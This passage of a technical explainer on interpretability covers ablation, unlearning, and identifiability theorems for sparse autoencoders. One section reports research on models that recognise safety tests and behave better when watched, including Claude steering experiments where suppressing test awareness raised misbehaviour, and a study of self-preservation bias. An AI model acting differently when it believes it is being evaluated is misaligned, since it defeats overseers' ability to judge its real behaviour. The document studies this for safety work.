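Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. The direction normally contributes $-1$, so it opposes the correct answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 0.5, which supports the correct answer. The direction still responds to the neurons in the same way as before, even though the change looks like compensation for the ablation.

Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups were already contributing before the main heads were gone. The other three heads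 did not follow the pattern, so some backups may work differently. The main experiments cover only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the share of negative slopes may be different for other tasks and directions.

A search for representations of truth can easily miss these directions. Many have little effect in the intact model or make the correct answer less likely, so a researcher who keeps only components that support the behaviour would discard them.

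Compensation also depends on which layer is ablated. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that models for tabular data usually recovered after researchers skipped a middle or late layer, but not after they skipped an early one.

### What to put in place of the removed part

A network needs some value where the removed component was. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Ahmad and colleagues' formula converts any replacement value $v$ into a dose,

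$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's values for a statement and its counterpart, and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's value minus the statement's own. For a true statement, $m = 5$ and $\Delta = -2$.

| Kind of ablation | Replacement value | In the example | Dose for a true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 0 | $-5$ |
| Mean | the average over a dataset | 5 | 0 |
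| Resample | the value from another input | 6 or 4 | 1 or $-1$ |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest average loss | depends on the network | depends on the network |

Zero ablation here replaces "true" with a signal for "false" five times as strong as normal, instead of removing the signal. Resampling leaves a true statement unchanged half the time and gives it the value for a false statement the other half, so researchers have to average over many draws. Mean ablation works well in this example, but it wouldn't for a pair of statements with values of 9 and 8, because setting the neuron to 5 would give the true statement a dose of $-7$.

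Zero ablation can also distort normalisation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the scale factor on all of them, mean ablation on 99% and resampling on 91%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been helping. The normalisation formula shows how this can happen. If the ratio in the earlier example were 1.06 instead of 1.02, removing the helpful head would raise the score by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale factor fixed.

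*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed replacing the ablated value with the constant that minimises the ablated model's average loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss on the data used to choose the optimal one. Resampling from unrelated inputs can't give a lower expected loss either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses that different constants give. If a behaviour disappears even under optimal ablation, an unnatural replacement value is less likely to be the cause. Li and Janson report that their method also finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation do.

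The test data still need to be balanced. If 90% of the statements are true, the best constant may be one that signals "true". The model could then answer correctly for 90% of the statements without the information the neuron normally carries.

Researchers face the same choice when they remove a direction instead of a component. INLP replaces the value along that direction with zero, and LEACE replaces it with the average.

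### When the behaviour disappears too easily

Zeroing a whole layer removes the bridge along with much else. A researcher can check for this damage by testing unrelated abilities and by removing other parts of the network that have a similar overall effect. Gong and colleagues did both. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them, and measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

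These checks can't reveal a copy that the network doesn't use on the test inputs. If the researcher has found only the travel direction for the bridge and all her test passages come from travel guides, deleting that direction removes the behaviour completely and does no other damage, even though the engineering direction is still in the network.

Testing more passages helps if she draws them at random from all mentions of the bridge. If the engineering direction handles 1% of the mentions, a random sample of 100 passages will miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss it 5% of the time. If the direction is active only in a kind of text that her collection lacks, testing more passages from the collection will not reveal it.

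### Relearning what was removed

Another way to check a deletion is to train the model again and see what comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this to test unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They fine-tuned the model on some of the facts that a method was supposed to have removed, then tested it on others from the same set that nobody could guess from the first group. If the method had erased the knowledge, learning the first group should not have brought back the second.

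For facts learned in pretraining, the attacker recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. A model that originally answered 80% of the questions correctly would get back to about 70%. The fine-tuning data did not contain these answers, so much of the information must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning can look more robust when researchers test it on facts they taught the model in a separate round of fine-tuning.

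*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, distinguishes methods that change the weights from those that intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. Methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions show what knowledge it retains. Deeb and Roger's result is strong evidence against that assumption. Editing activations leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may still represent the knowledge even when its answers no longer show it. Deleting the bridge directions at run time has the same weakness, and anyone with access to the weights can switch the deletion off.

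Relearning is harder to interpret for a concept than for a fact. If a model learns to recognise the bridge again after seeing new examples, it may have recovered an old representation or built a new one. The researcher could instead retrain the model on the year the bridge opened, then ask it what colour the bridge is. A correct answer would be better evidence that the old knowledge had survived, provided that a model that never learned about the bridge fails the same test. But it wouldn't show her where in the network the knowledge was. If the model answers incorrectly, a different method of retraining might still recover the knowledge.

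### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

AI developers test models for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Some developers therefore suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and repeat the scenarios. If the model still behaves well, they can conclude that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test, but only if their search found every such representation. Any that they missed could still be causing the good behaviour.

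Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they were active in a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases misbehaved more.

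In its conclusions, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* doesn't claim that the researchers found every such representation. Anthropic says the features it identified explain only a small part of the variation between trials, both in whether the model mentioned being tested and in whether it misbehaved. This doesn't directly measure what the search missed, because a feature that is equally active in every trial could have a large effect and still explain none of the differences between trials. Anthropic also says it does not yet understand the mechanism. It reports that in all its attempts at suppression, the model stayed at least about as well aligned as earlier models. This result applies only to the representations it suppressed, and the model might behave worse if someone suppressed the others too.

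Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. He adds that suppression made the model say less often that it was being tested, but may have had little effect on awareness it didn't state. If so, the limited effects are weak evidence that the model would behave equally well if it were unaware of being tested.

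Later models have not made the problem easier. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested.

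A model's explicit statements are a poor check on whether the suppression worked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model may distinguish tests from ordinary use internally even though its output rarely mentions this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test, so researchers can measure the marker instead of relying on explicit statements. Telling this model that a scenario was not a test reduced the marker to almost zero on every dataset. Steering along directions in its activations reduced it less. The directions may have captured only part of the representation, although an instruction in the prompt can also affect the marker in other ways.

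*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models were hiding a bias towards self-preservation because they recognised the test. Removing one direction for test awareness from Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B hardly changed the measured bias, which the researchers took as evidence against hidden bias. Amplifying the same direction lowered the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, so the direction can affect the result. But a second representation of being tested could have kept the measured bias low after the researchers removed the first, just as B keeps the network answering "bridge" when A is gone.

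If suppressing a direction for test awareness makes a model misbehave, the model may still recognise the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the direction may overlap with directions that control safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, so suppressing it could weaken refusals directly. Steering with features for other concepts can also change test awareness. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

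## Theorems that promise to recover every feature

Probing, erasure and ablation can each reveal a missed representation, but none can show that a search has found every one. A mathematical proof might, and several groups have proved that a search must recover every feature behind a set of activations if certain assumptions hold.

These proofs are about whether features are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely up to order and scale. Order and scale are arbitrary because the activation stays the same if the features are listed in a different order, or if a feature's vector is doubled in length and its strength is halved.

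The theorems treat an activation as $h = Dz$. The columns of the dictionary $D$ are the features' directions, called atoms, and the code $z$ gives the strength of each atom, with at most $k$ non-zero entries. A complete result has to identify both the dictionary and the code of each activation, and a code can be ambiguous even when we know the dictionary exactly.

### One activation with two readings

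Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular unit vectors $b$ for the Golden Gate Bridge and $s$ for San Francisco, and a third atom for postcards that happens to lie along their sum, $p = (b + s)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$b + s = \sqrt{2}\,p,$$

so this activation has two readings. Either the bridge and the city are both present with strength 1, or a postcard is present with strength 1.41 and the bridge and the city are absent. Nothing in the activation favours either reading. An SAE with the usual L1 penalty will choose the postcard, which has the lower total activation, even if the network wrote the bridge and the city.

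The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals zero. In this example, the spark is 3. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) builds on the classical result that if the spark is greater than $2k$, each activation has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active atoms.

To prove this, suppose $z$ and $z'$ are two such codes for the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If any entry were non-zero, the atoms for the non-zero entries would form a linearly dependent set of at most $2k$ atoms, which the condition rules out, so $z = z'$. With a spark of 3, codes with one active atom are unique, but codes with two need not be.

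Random directions satisfy the condition easily. Any $n + 1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark can't exceed $n + 1$, and randomly chosen directions reach that maximum with probability 1. In a layer with 768 dimensions, an activation built from random atoms would have a unique code even with 384 features active at once.

But a trained network's directions aren't random. If the seven weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle, an idealised version of what Engels and colleagues found, Tuesday's and Sunday's directions would add up to 1.25 times Monday's. The activation for Monday would then be identical to the activation for Tuesday and Sunday together, each with a strength of 0.80. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so a single such plane lowers the spark of the whole dictionary to 3 at most, and the theorem then covers only activations with one active feature.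 In practice this ambiguity may do little harm, because no token means both Tuesday and Sunday, but the theorem's condition doesn't reflect which features occur together.

### Directions that almost coincide

The spark also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being linearly dependent. Two unit-length atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are linearly independent, so they don't lower the spark. But they are only 0.32 apart, and a reconstruction error of 0.16 is enough to confuse one with the other.

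A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with this. It comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to SAEs. For unique codes, we need it to hold for every code $z$ with up to $2k$ active atoms:

$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|^2 \leq \|Dz\|^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\|z\|^2.$$

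The constant $\delta$ is 0 if the atoms in every such group are exactly perpendicular to each other. If $\delta$ is below 1, the spark is above $2k$, because no non-zero code with at most $2k$ non-zero entries can produce a zero activation.

The condition also limits the damage from imperfect reconstruction. If two codes both reproduce an activation to within $\varepsilon$, then $D(z - z')$ has a length of at most $2\varepsilon$, and so

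$$\|z - z'\| \leq \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

With perpendicular atoms, the codes can differ by at most twice the reconstruction error. If two atoms have a similarity of 0.95, $\delta$ is at least 0.95, and the bound grows to about nine times the error.

A researcher can't easily check whether her dictionary satisfies the condition. An SAE in Nelson and colleagues' experiments has 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time, so she would have to examine all of the roughly $6 \times 10^{169}$ groups of 80 latents. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every dictionary. Computing the spark is similarly difficult because any group of latents could be dependent.

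There is a quick test, but it is too weak here. If no two atoms have a similarity above $\mu$ in size, then $\delta$ is at most $(2k - 1)\mu$. For 40 active latents, $\mu$ would have to be below $1/79$, or 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with a similarity of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{4096 - 768}{768 \times 4095}} \approx 0.033.$$

The test therefore fails for every dictionary of this size, including those that satisfy the condition.

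### How often features may occur together

The results so far assume that the dictionary is known. A theorem about searching for features has to show that the data determine the dictionary too, and this requires assumptions about how features occur.

The oldest results do not cover superposition. *When Are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann et al., 2023) shows that classical methods such as independent component analysis can recover concepts from a trained network without labels, if the concepts vary independently and their values are not normally distributed. Normal distributions are excluded because two independent normal variables with equal variance look the same after any rotation, so no pair of directions stands out. In its standard form, independent component analysis finds at most $n$ directions in $n$ dimensions. Its guarantee also does not apply to the bridge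 and San Francisco, which are far from independent. The paper's guarantees for dependent concepts require further assumptions about how concepts combine to form an image.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, allow superposition and ask when the best possible SAE recovers the true features. Their SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, and has no biases or sparsity penalty. They prove that if no two feature directions have a positive dot product, the SAE recovers every true feature as the probability that any given feature is absent approaches 1. This solution is also unique when the SAE has as many latents as there are features.

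Both assumptions are very restrictive. The proof works because almost every activation that contains a feature contains only one. If features occur independently and only 1% of the activations with a feature may contain a second one, then about 98% of all activations must contain none. The assumption about directions allows at most $2n$ of them in a space of $n$ dimensions, since no two can have a positive dot product. Even the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network violates this assumption, because neighbouring corners are less than 90 degrees apart.

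Cui and colleagues show with two small examples that their SAE can fail when features do occur together. In one, the first of three features has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions. Feature strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$, which the SAE decodes as strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Both sets of strengths produce exactly the same activation, so the network has already discarded the information the SAE would need to tell them apart.

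In the other example, three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. From this activation, the SAE estimates strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. The network has lost the amount common to all three strengths. The SAE has also lost the second feature, which a better method could have recovered from the activation.

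Cui and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs generally fail unless the features are extremely sparse is too broad, because the result depends on the SAE's design. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered almost every feature when all were equally common, even with about 20 active at a time.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, replace extreme sparsity with a limit on how often features occur together. They assume that each activation contains at most a fixed number of features, that a feature is reasonably strong on average when present, and that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. For every pair of features, they also require

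$$\frac{\text{activations with both features}}{\text{activations with the first}} \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of features. If a layer has a million features, no feature may share even one in a thousand of its occurrences with any other particular feature.

Averaging all the activations that contain the bridge shows roughly why this helps. If no other feature often accompanies the bridge, the others mostly cancel out and the average points along the bridge's direction. But if San Francisco is nearly always present too, the average points between their two directions.

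In a synthetic test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the limit on co-occurrence is $1/16$, or about 6%. The share of features that Chen and colleagues' SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached this limit. The bridge and San Francisco co-occur far more than this, as does any specific feature that always appears with a general one, such as "golden retriever" with "dog".

Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the data determine the features even if the number of features is unknown. But their definition of identifiability is looser than usual. It allows another dictionary to fit the data equally well, as long as its atoms fall into separate groups and a suitably weighted sum of each group is roughly one true feature. A dictionary that splits the bridge into several latents can therefore satisfy the theorem. If a researcher finds one of these latents, the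 theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the whole group or give her a way to find the others.

The definition is realistic, since SAEs do split features. However, a context-specific direction can violate the co-occurrence limit. Suppose one bridge direction is active only in travel writing, and the network also has a feature for travel writing. Then the bridge direction is never active without the travel-writing feature. Concepts usually fragment into one direction per context, and the theorem doesn't cover this case whenever the network also represents the contexts.

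Chen and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm finds the features, which most identifiability results only assume. Their proof uses a considerably simplified algorithm. The features have random directions, the biases are fixed, and the SAE's output is so small that each latent trains almost independently of the others. Under suitable conditions, at least one latent ends up aligned with each feature. In their synthetic experiment, the SAE had 2,048 latents for 256 features, and the guarantee doesn't specify which latents are aligned. They also tested a more practical version, which the proof doesn't cover, on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

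### Only what the output depends on

The theorems of Zhou and Klindt start from the task a network was trained on, and one of them does not rule out a redundant copy of a feature.

They suppose that each input comes from hidden variables $z$, such as whether the bridge is present, and that the scores of the correct labels are linear in these variables, $W^* z$. A network turns the input into an activation $h(z)$ with $m$ dimensions, and a final linear layer $U$, the readout, turns that into label scores. Let $n'$ be the rank of $W^*$, the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that affect the labels. If $m$ is at least $n'$ and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then

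$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0.$$

The part that the readout uses, $Az$, is a linear function of the hidden variables. The other part, $\nu(z)$, can be anything, because it doesn't affect the readout's output or the loss.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the readout reads the bridge signal from the first and ignores the second. The second could be constantly zero, random noise, or a perfect copy of the bridge signal. All three networks have the same loss and satisfy the theorem. If a researcher deletes the first coordinate in the network with the copy, a probe can still read the bridge signal from the second, and a new readout could use it after further training.

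Zhou and Klindt prove more for sparse variables. They assume that the labels depend on $z$ only through a compressed version $A^* z$, that at most $k$ variables are active at once, and that the spark of $A^*$ is greater than $2k$. Then $A$ and $A^*$ map exactly the same vectors to zero, so they have the same spark, and each activation's visible part, $Az$, has only one code with $k$ or fewer active variables. This theorem does cover superposition, because there can be more variables than the activation has dimensions.

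The theorem recovers the value of each variable. With a complete list of the variables, we could tell whether the bridge is present in each input, but we couldn't find every place in the activation that records it. Even in the visible part, the theorem gives the bridge only one column of $A$. If the network writes the bridge along two directions that the readout uses, that column is their sum.

Recovering the codes also requires knowing $A$, and the theorem does not show how to learn it from activations. Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 variables in eight dimensions. When they supplied $A$, a standard sparse method recovered the variables almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time. When the method had to learn the dictionary without labels, as an SAE does, the recovered variables had an average correlation with the true ones of about 0.86 with one active, and notably lower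 with two or three. Most of the difficulty in this test therefore came from finding the dictionary, which a search of a trained network has to do.

The setting of this result is also very different from the inside of a language model. The result concerns the last activation before a linear readout and assumes that training found the best possible solution. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the labels depend on more combinations of variables than the activation has dimensions, the best network is generally non-linear in the variables, and the guarantee fails. They regard the assumption that a true set of sparse variables exists as the largest gap between their theory and real data, and suggest that whether such a set exists may be a philosophical question that no amount of data can settle.

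### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can train an SAE twice and compare the results even without a list of a language model's true features. Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability in terms of stability, calling an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

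They first prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough. In a simple case of their construction, a dictionary contains four atoms in one plane:

$$(1, 0), \quad (0, 1), \quad (0.89, 0.45), \quad (0.45, 0.89).$$

The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms. It is also 0.745 times the third plus 0.745 times the fourth. Both decompositions reconstruct it exactly with two atoms, so two SAEs with this same dictionary can activate different latents for the same input. In general, for any continuous encoder that reconstructs the data with such a dictionary, there is another that is just as accurate but activates different latents on some inputs.

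The proof constructs an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. It therefore shows that ambiguous dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. Nelson and colleagues describe the result as well known in the older literature on sparse codes.

Their positive theorem avoids checking every group of atoms. It requires the isometry condition only for groups that the data produce: take any two inputs, combine the latents active on either, and the condition must hold for that combined group. It also requires that

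- for each latent, some two inputs have that latent, and no other, in common;
- the strengths of the active latents vary enough from input to input;
- the reconstruction error stays below a strict limit on every input.

Two SAEs that meet these requirements must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

The argument is geometric. The $k$ latents active on an input span a flat patch of activation space. If both SAEs accurately reconstruct the varied activations on this patch, the second SAE must have a patch in almost the same position. Two patches that share only the bridge latent meet along that latent's direction, so the matching patches in the second SAE must meet along nearly the same line. This pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other.

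The limit on the error is far below what SAEs achieve. Even if all the relevant atoms are exactly perpendicular, the theorem requires an error of at most

$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are and can't be much above 1 if activations have length 1. With 40 active latents, the error must be below about 0.7% of the activation's length on every input. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the most accurate SAE in the paper had a mean squared error of 0.148, which is a typical error of 38%. The limit may be stricter than necessary, though, because one of their SAEs was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data with an error of about 3%.

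It is also hard to tell whether an SAE meets the data-limited isometry condition. Nelson and colleagues measure how far the atoms in an observed group of 80 are from perpendicular on average. Their score is the mean of $(\lambda_i - 1)^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of the atoms' dot products. The theorem depends on the worst eigenvalue instead, as they point out. A group with redundant atoms can therefore score well but fail the condition. If two of the 80 atoms were identical and all other pairs were perpendicular, the eigenvalues would be 0, 2 and 78 ones. The condition would fail completely because of the 0, but the score would be $2/80 = 0.025$, much better than the 0.114 they measured for an SAE trained to improve this score.

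They then tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding one at a time: activations that can be negative, a penalty that reduces this score, and an encoder that refines its code in several steps. They compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed. In the table, "directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched latents. "Active latents" is the number of latents that both SAEs activate on the same input, divided by the number that either activates.

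| | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With all the changes, the SAE was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data. On Pythia, it reconstructed activations best but was slightly less stable than plain TopK, so the stability on synthetic data did not carry over to the real model. An overlap of 0.38 means that two SAEs with 40 active latents each share about 22 of them. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, but acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small.

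After the paper was accepted, the team used the model GPT-6 Astra to help translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They found that one assumption was too weak. It required varied codes among inputs that activate the same latents in the first SAE, but the proof needs varied codes among inputs that also activate the same latents in the second. They strengthened the assumption, and the conclusion still holds. The computer-checked version covers the main geometric argument but not the step from the new assumption to the varied codes.

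### Why agreement does not establish truth

The requirement that every latent can be isolated excludes redundant copies. Suppose the network always writes the bridge along two directions at once, and a dictionary lists both. Any two inputs that share one direction also share the other, so neither can be isolated, even if each copy has its own noise. Copies that point in nearly the same direction are also a problem for the isometry condition, and exact duplicates lower the spark to 2.

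But Nelson and colleagues' requirements apply to what the SAE has learned, not to the network's own features. An SAE that merges the two bridge directions into one latent can satisfy all of these requirements. The theorem then guarantees that a second SAE that satisfies them will merge the directions too, so the two runs will agree without revealing that there were two copies.

The same thing can happen with features that a search ought to separate. Suppose the bridge never appears without San Francisco. Passages about the city alone have an activation along $s$, and passages about the bridge have one along $s + b$, with strengths that vary between passages. The true dictionary, $s$ and $b$, fails the requirement, because every input that contains the bridge also contains the city. An SAE can instead have one latent along $s$ and another along $s + b$, with only one active at a time. This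 SAE reconstructs every passage perfectly and meets every requirement, and any other SAE of the same size that does so must learn the same two latents.

This is feature absorption, and here the theorem guarantees that the absorbed dictionary is stable. It has no guarantee for the true one.

Nelson and colleagues call stability a prerequisite for recovering the true features, because two runs that find different mechanisms can't both have found the true one. That doesn't quite follow for concepts that can be tiled in several correct ways, such as the weekdays. They also say they cannot claim that their SAEs recover any particular set of true features, or that the SAEs would remain stable on data unlike the training data. If the training data contain no engineering texts, every run could agree on the same list of bridge latents and miss the same direction.

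## What a search of a finished network cannot rule out

Missing texts are a problem for any search, not only for SAEs. Every search of a finished network is limited in its inputs, its readers (probes or other programs that try to extract a concept) and its time. Under each of these limits a researcher can still prove something, but never that nothing is left to find.

### Features that never appeared in the sample

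Suppose a researcher examines $n$ independent passages and a particular feature is active in none of them. If its true frequency is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. That falls to 5% when $pn$ reaches 3, so she can conclude with 95% confidence that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

For a million passages, the bound is three in a million. If people then use the model on a billion passages of the same kind, the feature could still be active in 3,000 of them.

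The passages have to be independent. A document that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge once tends to mention it again, so a million tokens from 1,000 documents are closer to 1,000 samples than to a million. If the feature appears in none of those documents, the researcher can conclude only that it appears in fewer than 0.3% of documents. She also has to recognise the feature when it appears. If her method detects it only half the time, the bound doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

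The $3/n$ bound covers one feature at a time. If a network has 1,000 features that each have a frequency of $3/n$, about 50 will be absent from the sample. If there could be a million features, a researcher who wants to be 95% sure of seeing every one above a threshold frequency has to set the threshold at $\ln(10^6/0.05)/n$, or about $17/n$.

As with ablation tests, none of this applies to passages from a different source.

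### Estimating how much is missing

The features that appeared only once give some information about those that never appeared. Statisticians call the task of estimating what a sample missed the unseen species problem. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces the problem from counts of Alpine plants and butterflies to Good and Turing's wartime codebreaking and an estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for types that don't exist.

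If $m_1$ species appear exactly once among $n$ observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is a new species is

$$\frac{m_1}{n}.$$

The chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species can be estimated as $m_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $m_1$ is the number of species that appeared exactly once. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) describes this method as reliable. If we set aside each observation in turn, its species is missing from the others only if it appeared once, so a share $m_1/n$ of the observations would have been new.

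Suppose a researcher has 10,000 passages that mention the bridge, and the network represents the bridge with a single direction in each passage, though not always the same one. She finds 20 directions, five of which appear in only one passage each. The next passage then has about a 0.05% chance of using a direction she hasn't seen. She still doesn't know how many unseen directions there are. There could be one that is used in one passage in 2,000, or 100 that are each used in one in 200,000.

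A real activation contains many features at once, and *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites a version of the estimator for such data. By the same reasoning, $m_1/n$ is then the expected number of new features in the next activation. A researcher could also plot the number of features found against the sample size and extend the curve. According to *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, such curves seem to give good estimates of the number of species, but nobody has justified them theoretically.

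These methods assume that she would notice a new feature if it appeared, but an SAE can show her only the features it has latents for. If it has no latent for the engineering direction, it will miss that direction however many passages it processes. Given enough text, every latent will have been active more than once, so $m_1$ is zero and the methods estimate that nothing is missing. But this shows only that the text has activated every latent in the dictionary, which may still lack many of the network's features.

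### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, and $m$ of the second catch have marks, the estimated population is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This is called capture–recapture. Two SAEs could serve as the two catches, such as the pair that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B, which had 131,072 latents each and shared 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose did not estimate a total, but a simple calculation with their figures gives

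$$N = \frac{131{,}072^2}{0.30 \times 131{,}072} = \frac{131{,}072}{0.30} \approx 437{,}000.$$

The two SAEs have about 223,000 different latents between them, so some 214,000 features would be missing from both.

This estimate is worth little, because it counts every latent as a real feature of the network. Suppose that all the shared latents are real but only some of the others are:

| Share of unshared latents that are real features | Estimated features in the network | Missing from both SAEs |
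|---|---|---|
| All | 437,000 | 214,000 |
| Half | 185,000 | 54,000 |
| None | 39,000 | 0 |

The overlap is 30% in every row, so it can't tell us whether the SAEs missed most of the features or none.

There is some reason to doubt the top row. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 network whose weights were still random. Few latents reappeared between training runs, yet some had descriptions that predicted their activity well. So unshared latents can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. In their synthetic model, 20 of the 100 features lay in one plane, and latents for these had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. If two SAEs each had 20 latents in that plane, capture–recapture would estimate 80 features there instead of the actual 20.

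The method also assumes that all features are equally easy to find, which the data contradict. If they were equally easy to find, doubling the size of both SAEs would double the share of latents they have in common, but larger SAEs share a smaller fraction. Given the 42% overlap between SAEs on Pythia 160M, the chance of a latent being absent from eight other SAEs should have been $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, but it was about 35%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the number of latents unique to one SAE seems to level off above zero as the number of SAEs grows.

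Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same split more clearly with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

Among real features, such differences make the estimate too low. Suppose a network has 1,000 features that every SAE finds and 9,000 that each SAE finds with a probability of 10%. Each SAE then finds 1,900 features, and two SAEs share 1,090, which gives an estimate of 3,300 features instead of the true 10,000. Latents that don't correspond to real features make the estimate too high. Since both errors are probably present and we don't know their sizes, 437,000 is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

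### Readers that nobody tried

Even with unlimited data, a failed probe shows only that probes of that kind can't find the concept. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of readers $V$. Let $H_V(Y)$ be the lowest average loss with which a reader in $V$ can predict a label $Y$ without seeing the activation $X$, and let $H_V(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest loss after seeing it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct label. The usable information is the improvement,

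$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If $V$ contains every possible reader, this is the ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the original text, although someone who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. Computation such as decryption can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. A non-linear layer does this when it makes a concept readable to a linear probe.

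Linear guardedness means that the usable information is zero when $V$ contains only linear readers. After the erasure in the two-context example, a reader that can multiply two coordinates could still recover about 0.72 of the original bit.

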